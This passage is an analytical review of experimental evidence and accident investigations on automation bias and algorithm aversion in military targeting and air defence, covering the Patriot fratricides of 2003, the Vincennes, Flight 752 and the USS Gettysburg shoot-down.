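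The practice scores give a rough upper limit on how often people rejected correct advice. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice differed from the person's first answer in about 24 per cent of the civilians' trials and 12 per cent of the cadets'. Some of those people accepted the correction, so the true rates of rejection must be lower. Kahn and colleagues note that a person may keep her answer because she is confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm. The 45 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that soldiers reject good advice from machines, and it can't show that they reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

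### Strikes proposed by software and by human analysts

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, provides better evidence for algorithm aversion. In two experiments in Israel, they used a replica of a military targeting decision-support system, including its interface, to test how it affected decisions about strikes. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. The study is much larger than the other military experiments described here, and its material is closer to a real target nomination than pictures of aircraft or a robot's assessment of a symbol.

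In Shereshevsky's summary of the results (*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too much on a single study. He also complains that the claim that officers will defer to AI is becoming conventional wisdom because legal scholars keep repeating it, although it has not been tested.

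The result counts against one version of that claim, in which people approve a strike more readily because a computer proposed it. The participants approved such strikes less readily. But the result doesn't show whether they would catch a bad nomination. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 nominations from analysts and 100 from software, and 20 in each batch are bad. She can't tell good nominations from bad, and she approves 90 per cent of the analysts' and 75 per cent of the software's. Comparing the two rates would show algorithm aversion, but her review would still be a rubber stamp, because she would approve 15 of the software's 20 bad nominations.

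The comparison also uses human analysts as the standard, and officers may trust analysts too much. If both sources are right 60 per cent of the time, an officer who treats the analysts as 95 per cent reliable and the software as 85 per cent reliable overtrusts both. If the software is less accurate than the analysts, approving fewer of its nominations is sensible and not a case of aversion. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to include nominations known to be bad.

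Even the larger gap at high collateral damage could come from a consistent policy. An officer might think an analyst's nomination is 90 per cent likely to be right and the software's 80 per cent. When few civilians are at risk, she might require 70 per cent before approving a strike, and she would approve both. When many are at risk, she might require 85 per cent, and she would approve only the analyst's. Her confidence in each source is the same in both cases, but the difference between them affects her decision only when many civilians are at risk.

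The effect of the added detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. The abstract attributes it to "explainable AI" features, which it says led to more thoughtful evaluation as well as less aversion. Shereshevsky describes the same result by saying that more detailed information closed the gap between the groups. If the detail allowed participants to check whether a man was a militant, it would have helped them reject bad nominations as well as accept good ones. If it only made the system look thorough, it would have raised approval of both, so aversion would fall and more bad strikes would go ahead. The closing of the gap between the two sources is compatible with either possibility, so an army shouldn't treat it as proof that explanations make approval safer.

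The setting may also have encouraged caution. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, cites reports about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza as a reason for the research. Participants who had heard the same reports could have guessed that approving the computer's target would look careless. That would not explain why more detail closed the gap, unless the detail also gave them a defensible reason to approve.

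### Labels on a video feed

In the Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues, the 81 trainee officers could watch the possible target themselves, whereas the Israeli participants had to depend on information that somebody or something else had gathered. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and clicked a mouse to shoot. In one setting, a person came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software.

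The labels had no significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest this may be because the briefing warned that labels might be wrong and because people tend to trust their own eyes. They also say their scenarios were simplified, which made the right answer more obvious than it would be in combat.

But the trainees often misjudged the footage themselves. If the published estimates are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of model, then with the clearer footage of the cabin, trainees decided correctly in about 93 per cent of the clips with a rifle but only about 29 per cent of those with a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person carrying the camera. With the less clear footage, they spared that person even less often. There was therefore plenty of room for a trustworthy label to improve their decisions. The second setting was much easier,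 with about 95 per cent of decisions correct, which left little for a label to improve.

This makes the lack of an effect more worrying than "no automation bias" sounds. If trainees ignored the labels, wrong ones did no harm, but correct ones couldn't stop them from shooting someone holding a camera. However, the model gives only the labels' average effect across both objects, so the labels could still have helped somewhat in the camera clips.

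The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four models, one for each combination of setting and image quality. The standard errors of the label estimates range from 0.21 to 0.43. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. In the most precise model, trainees were right about 70 per cent of the time on average, and the experiment was likely to detect the effect of a type of label only if it raised that figure to about 81 per cent or lowered it to about 56 per cent. The other models were less sensitive. Dobos and colleagues report no power calculation, and their finding that the labels had "no real impact" is better read as no large impact.

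Together, the Australian result and the aircraft task still suggest that military trainees don't automatically believe a label on a screen when they can see the object it describes. An officer reviewing a man's phone records and contacts can't check a label by sight in the same way.

### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets and trainee officers have little experience of command. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) instead surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army might use in a large war, then rated how far they trusted it. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's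 purpose and precision, how much control a human kept, and how many civilians died.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation.

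Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between a precise system and an imprecise one when somebody describes the difference to them. The officers were also not especially hostile to AI, although Lushenko (2024) had written in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members question the merits of teaming up with machines. Average trust in the conjoint experiment stayed above the middle of the scale for almost every feature, and dropped just below it, to 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians.

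The ratings don't show what the officers would do with a nomination. The officers had no target to judge and no advice to accept or reject. They also knew how many civilians the system killed, which an officer can only estimate before a strike. What people say about a machine can also be a poor predictor of how they use it, as it was in Dzindolet's and Skitka's experiments.

The preference for shared control could also weaken review. Officers who trust a system more because a human supervises it may check its output less themselves. If the supervisor in turn assumes that the officers will check it, they are trusting a review that nobody carries out. Lushenko's survey didn't test this, but the risk is realistic where one team produces nominations and another approves them.

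### Why some experiments find deference and others don't

The difference between soldiers and civilians can't explain all of these results. In *Split-Second Decisions*, an AI's wrong advice about bombing swayed cadets and officers in morally difficult cases. The West Point cadets, by contrast, had a picture with three features to compare, and the Australian trainees had a video. Participants in Holbrook's task had only a fading memory of a symbol. These results suggest that both soldiers and civilians rely on a machine most when nothing in front of them seems to settle the question.

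People's confidence may matter as much as the quality of their evidence. Trainees who shot the person with the camera presumably thought they had seen a weapon, so a correct label had to overcome their confidence. Holbrook's participants rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100 and were easily swayed. If this is right, the same officer could ignore a sound warning about a figure on live video and accept a false nomination based on phone records. Her confidence in each case would explain the difference better than a general bias toward or aversion to automation.

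A warning that the machine can err is probably not the main reason the results differ, because both the Australian briefing and the robot's introduction in Holbrook's experiments included one. Asking people to commit to an answer before they receive advice doesn't explain the difference either, since both the West Point task and Holbrook's did this.

The studies also made different comparisons. Holbrook and the aircraft studies compared people's answers before and after advice, the Australian study compared labelled and unlabelled video, and the Israeli study compared a machine with human analysts. An officer who approved fewer of the machine's nominations than an analyst's would be averse to the machine by the Israeli measure. She could still abandon her own correct judgement whenever the machine contradicted her, as many of Holbrook's participants did.

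All of these experiments are too short to show whether people gradually check a reliable machine less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts. The aircraft task had ten scored trials and the Australian one had 12 clips. The advice in the aircraft task was also no better than chance. An officer at work may have a queue of target nominations and a commander who expects her to clear it, whereas no participant in these studies had to answer to a commander.

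## Investigations of the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence systems operated by US Army crews shot down two allied aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles, killing three airmen. In 2004, Cummings cited the losses as an example of automation bias. The inquiries only partly support that interpretation, and it isn't clear that anyone meant to fire in the second case.

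### What the software did and what the crew could do

A Patriot battery had a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sat at screens. The battery reported to a battalion command post that coordinated several batteries. *FM 44-100-2*, a US Army field manual, lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar. Roughly, classification determines what kind of object the radar is tracking, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whose it is.

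The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry into the first shoot-down. The board found that the Patriot software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the coded friend-or-foe query. If a friendly aircraft's transponder failed, nothing marked the aircraft as friendly, and the missing reply also counted towards classifying it as a hostile missile.

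John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley describes the crew as in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use this mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the defence.

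Semi-automatic mode doesn't guarantee a considered decision either. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, argues that when a system runs at machine speed, the power to approve can be reduced to a limited time in which to veto. For the first of the 2003 losses, the Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, says they had less than ten seconds. The crew might have had time to ask a question over the radio in a minute, but barely enough to read a number off the screen in ten seconds. Neither source specifies when the period began. Both could be right if the minute began when the symbol appeared and the ten seconds when the crew was able to fire, but that is a guess.

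### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The software's classification already depended on the lack of a reply, which may have looked to the crew like separate evidence.

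A reply to the battery's friend-or-foe query would have saved the Tornado. The identification system has several modes that can work in parallel. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The Tornado's ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the power failure disabled every mode.

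The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A procedure existed for aircraft in that condition, but the airmen did not know they needed it. They followed the published route home, which did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

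The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it covered generic threats more than Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. The crew could not have counted on that, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have meant being hit.

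Accounts differ on the firing mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator accepted the software's wrong identification. This fits the British account, in which the crew had time to decide and then launched. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Hawley traces both losses to the Army's decision to use automatic mode but doesn't specify which mode this battery was in. He mentions an automatic mode for ballistic missiles in connection with the second loss. The accounts would be consistent if the battery was automatic against ballistic missiles and semi-autonomous against anti-radiation missiles, but none of them confirms this. The mode affects what the crew did wrong, because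 they approved a wrong recommendation if Scharre is right, but would only have failed to stop one if the battery was in automatic mode.

The two governments also stressed different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He named the transponder, but also the American Patriot system's wide software criteria and weak rules of engagement.

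### The F/A-18

A day after the Tornado loss, a US F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto it. The Associated Press reported that the missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

Commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot launch. Hawley writes that batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

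On 2 April, the Navy pilot Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier with another F/A-18 after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

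Hawley describes the order differently. The tactical director at the command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. Under the measure meant to restore human control, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The Army later gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

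The accounts also disagree about what the radar detected. In Central Command's version, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. According to Hawley, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. In his account, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile using its own seeker, found none, and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that operators could open a display showing whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had looked at it. About 100 miles to the south, the label for the second F/A-18 on another battery's screen changed from unknown track to ballistic missile. That crew had more time, and despite orders to launch, its officers examined the flight data first and did not shoot the aircraft down.

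If this is accurate, it is the best evidence from either incident that a crew could detect the error using information in its own control station. But Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, left before the shoot-down and relied on unnamed sources for his account of it. He also says in one place that the Tornado appeared on radar as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. And if interference produced the track that led to White's death, the track's displayed speed might have matched a missile's.

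Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, and the command post worked from the batteries' reports.

These soldiers also had reason to distrust their screens. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre when a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching an apparent missile. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April looked unlike the earlier false ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The next day, the same battery's screen showed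 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they held fire because they did not trust the system.

Officials reached different conclusions about whether the soldiers had done anything wrong. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that they had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no details of how. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight, a criticism he considers hindsight.

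### Hawley's diagnosis

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the fratricides. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

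Hawley traces the losses to years before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Parasuraman and Riley had called this abuse of automation, and Hawley calls it undisciplined automation. Operational tests showed that the software misclassified tracks. The developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested the assumption, and information about the weakness did not reach the training courses. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's inquiry criticised the training as rote drill, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

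In Hawley's view, this created the conditions for automation bias, and the crews did what their training and command culture had taught them to do. Blaming the crews would overlook the earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

Hawley's account is convincing about the organisation but cannot show what the two crews were thinking. Vane didn't want another dissection of the incidents, and the team built a broad causal model instead of reconstructing step by step what each operator saw and did. Vane had also complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the work. Hawley himself had warned in a 1992 paper of trouble if the Army kept using automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. The earlier warning counts in his favour, but it also means that he began the assessment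 with an explanation already in mind.

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that when the Army hasn't trained a crew well enough, its weapon becomes "a de facto fully automated system". He had been more cautious in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), writing that poor training combined with extensive automation "can result in" such a system. The reasoning is that a crew that can't tell when the software is wrong has no grounds for refusing its advice, so the weapon will fire at the same targets it would with nobody at the controls. For Hawley, real control requires enough information to understand the situation and enough expertise to interpret that information.

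The claim depends on how an untrained crew behaves when it is unsure. If soldiers have learned to approve by drill, it holds in either mode. If they freeze, a semi-automatic battery holds fire and an automatic one shoots, so the mode still matters. Training also can't replace missing information. A more expert crew might have doubted the Tornado track, but it would still have had only a relayed radio link to its battalion headquarters. Hawley himself is no longer sure what adequate training would mean for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems, because he thinks people are very poor at staying alert for rare failures. If he is right, well-trained crews may not be much safer.

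### How much automation bias explains

Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame makes little sense when several different changes would each have prevented a loss, because the percentages don't add up to 100. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado loss, and tighter classification criteria or a short delay probably would have too.

The evidence is strongest for the transponder, because the British board stated that a Mode 4 reply would have stopped the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile. The transponder's part in the second loss is less clear, because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war but did not tie this to White's aircraft.

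Misclassification was involved in both losses, and the software was poorly suited to the war. It was designed for heavy missile attacks, but according to the Defense Science Board, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a ballistic missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as the crews engaged real ones. Software with an error rate that low would seem very reliable to its users.

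The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with other units. In the F/A-18 case, contact between units let a mistake spread and made it seem confirmed. The Defense Science Board recommended better sharing of information. This could have helped the first crew, but sharing tracks does not help if every battery makes the same error.

Doctrine and deference are harder to separate, because the crews were ordered and drilled to trust the system. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, automation bias also requires contrary evidence within the person's practical reach. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little. The flight profile, the symbol and the missing reply were all consistent with a missile, and most of the information that could have corrected the mistake was on a network the crew could not reach or would have appeared only if they had waited. They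 might have reasoned that transponders often fail and that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, but their training had not prepared them to think that way. Automation bias may have made them more willing to fire, but the inquiry gives more support to the view that they followed their doctrine on bad information.

In the F/A-18 case, deference to the automation may explain why operators believed they were seeing a missile, if the speed display would have shown that it was a jet. It doesn't explain the launch in Hawley's version, where the director expected the system to wait for a further order. The director misjudged what the automation would do, which is different from trusting its advice too much. Deference comes closer to explaining the shot in Central Command's version, where the command post believed the tracks and ordered the launch.

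Scharre treats the losses as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. The term fits the way small faults combined, but earlier warnings fit less well with the claim that nobody can foresee such combinations. Exercises had shown that Mode 4 was unreliable, tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, and crews had reported false missiles before the invasion. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the Mode 4 problem had never led to a robust fix.

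### What the losses show about frequency

The 18 per cent figure is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the chance that a crew will accept a false track. It is also very imprecise because there were only 11 engagements. If these were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The same two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 coalition sorties.

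Estimating how often crews deferred to the software requires knowing how many false missile tracks they could have fired on. Riggs writes of hundreds of false tracks. If crews could have fired on 200, they did so in 1 per cent of cases. But nobody has published such a count, and many of the false tracks may not have met the conditions for firing. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working when White died, so investigators could not easily have recovered the number.

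Hawley's team saw similar fratricides, and conditions that could lead to them, in a later operational test of new Patriot software. He calls them "all-too-frequent" but gives no rate, and the crews in that test were also poorly trained. After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and they launched nothing for the rest of the war. The 11 engagements also can't show how often crews correctly overruled the software, because they exclude tracks that crews declined to fire on.

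## Investigations of other air-defence shoot-downs

The cruiser USS Vincennes had accurate data when it shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In the Patriot losses of 2003, by contrast, the crews fired after the software mislabelled friendly aircraft. The Vincennes case is some evidence against deference to machines as the main reason crews shoot down the wrong aircraft, because crews who defer should make fewer such mistakes when the machine's data is right.

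### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10.17 a.m., 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes earlier. The flight lasted seven minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

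The crew's first error came when the sailor responsible for identification announced an F-14 fighter. He had seen code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. But the Aegis tapes contain no Mode II reply from the airliner. Throughout the flight, it answered friend-or-foe queries with code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use.

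Fogarty attributes the reply to a different aircraft. The sailor was reading a separate device that queried a fixed area, and that area did not follow the airliner when he selected it on his console. For almost 90 seconds he was still querying the area around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply.

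The second error concerned altitude. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and he repeated this whenever the ship's internal circuit was free. The airliner was climbing steadily. It was at 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile and 13,500 feet when it was hit. The sailor's own console would have shown the altitude rising. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He told investigators that he had relied on people he had worked with and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer.

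Rogers had also asked the admiral commanding the task force for approval to engage the supposed F-14. The admiral agreed but told him to warn it first. The admiral had no live data link to the ship and could not check the identification. Asking him could therefore have saved the airliner only if its pilot heard the warning, realised it was meant for him and turned away. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be monitoring the distress frequency, and found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

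Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice. They suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports warned of an assault over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

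The inquiry also offered a simpler explanation for the altitude reports. The sailor may have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. An aircraft closing from 11 miles to 10 and then 9 would seem to be descending if listeners took the numbers for thousands of feet. The inquiry could not establish which explanation was right.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

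In their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They cite the 2024 comparison of Patriot and Aegis, in which Kahn and colleagues also wrote that the system identified the aircraft as civilian.

The Navy's investigation doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of it that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not judge the size of an aircraft. A crew member first labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 on the large display. Aegis did correctly record the aircraft's course, speed, altitude and transponder code. These were consistent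 with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civil air routes.

The investigation also does not describe anyone seeing a correct identification and disbelieving it. The officer who advised Rogers trusted his colleagues and did not look at the data. This resembles weak automation bias, except that he deferred to people instead of a machine. Another officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

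The case is therefore evidence that people can override good data, but not that the crew did so because they distrusted a computer. The transponder error began when a sailor believed a piece of equipment. Relying more on the computer would have helped with altitude. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged it to be no threat. His reasons included how far from his ship the aircraft would pass and what an F-14 could do to a ship, so he could have reached the same conclusion even if he believed it was an F-14. His judgement therefore does not show that the Sides crew read the data correctly where the Vincennes crew misread it. Two of his crew recalled recognising a flight carrying pilgrims and reporting this to the officer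 directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down the airliner.

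In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators found that the unit had not realigned its radar properly after moving, so the bearings on its screen were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. When he got no answer, he fired without the permission that the procedures required.

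If this account is right, the operator trusted a faulty instrument, but that isn't enough to show automation bias. The Iranian report describes a wrong bearing, not software that labelled the airliner hostile or recommended an attack. By its account, the operator also went ahead without the second opinion that the rules required.

Canada, many of whose citizens died, called the report incomplete and said it contained no hard evidence. A Canadian forensic team concluded in June 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that senior officials had ordered the attack. But it blamed the Iranian authorities for putting him in that position and for leaving the airspace open. A misalignment that large would also have put other aircraft in the wrong place, which raises a question about the crew's vigilance. Without the unit's recordings and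 the operator's full testimony, outsiders can't tell what he could have checked.

### USS Gettysburg

The investigation of USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, comes closest to blaming excessive trust in technology. On 22 December 2024, the ship's crew fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. They had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

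The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the investigation found that crew members throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on information from the ship's technology. It put most of the blame on the commanding officer.

Systems on USS Gettysburg had been failing for weeks before the shoot-down. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, suffered repeated outages, and the ship's friend-or-foe equipment had several intermittent faults. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the friend-or-foe system was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft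 overhead was also having problems.

A fault in the friend-or-foe system can make a missing reply much weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system shows a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault makes the ship miss half the replies, silence is only about twice as likely. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as roughly 25 times stronger evidence than it is.

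Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as attributing the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system were working. This is over-trust in the ordinary sense, but whether it was automation bias depends on who knew about the faults. If nobody had told a sailor about them, the problem was missing information. The case for automation bias is stronger for the commanding officer, because the investigators concluded that he could have understood and mitigated both the equipment's deficiencies and the crew's lack of proficiency.

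Some of the false beliefs had causes other than equipment. Sailors aboard the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Navy had reassigned some of the night's strike aircraft to defend against incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the ship's commanding officer. His crew had not taken part in planning the mission, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. One official in the group complained that its joint training at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to repeat anything that went wrong.

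The crew tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times. Neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone reports whether Aegis or a sailor then labelled the jets as missiles, so their accounts don't establish that anyone followed a wrong recommendation from the software. The mistake may have been closer to an error of omission, in which the crew failed to recognise friendly aircraft because the equipment did not mark them as friendly.

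There was some contrary evidence elsewhere in the group. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where others had seen a cruise missile, and somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had flown well before then, so a faster order might not have saved the first jet, but it would have mattered if the ship had fired at the third jet it was targeting.

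Navy officials told reporters that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. They had also found a fleet-wide problem with how Aegis worked with friend-or-foe equipment.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues (2024) call the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode a "bias towards the system" and the Navy's use of several sailors to identify an Aegis track a "bias towards the human". They treat the Vincennes shoot-down as proof that the Navy's approach can also fail, because people under extreme stress may misread a system they have been taught to question.

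Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism is weak. The training manual with warnings about faulty friend-or-foe equipment dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

The manual also leaves less room for doubt than the contrast suggests. If an aircraft doesn't answer, sailors should try to get other aircraft to look at it. If time is short and they still can't get the correct response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The warning about faulty equipment therefore changes the outcome only if the crew has time to act on it. Without that time, a crew following the manual would treat a friendly jet with a broken transponder much as the Patriot crew treated the British Tornado in 2003.

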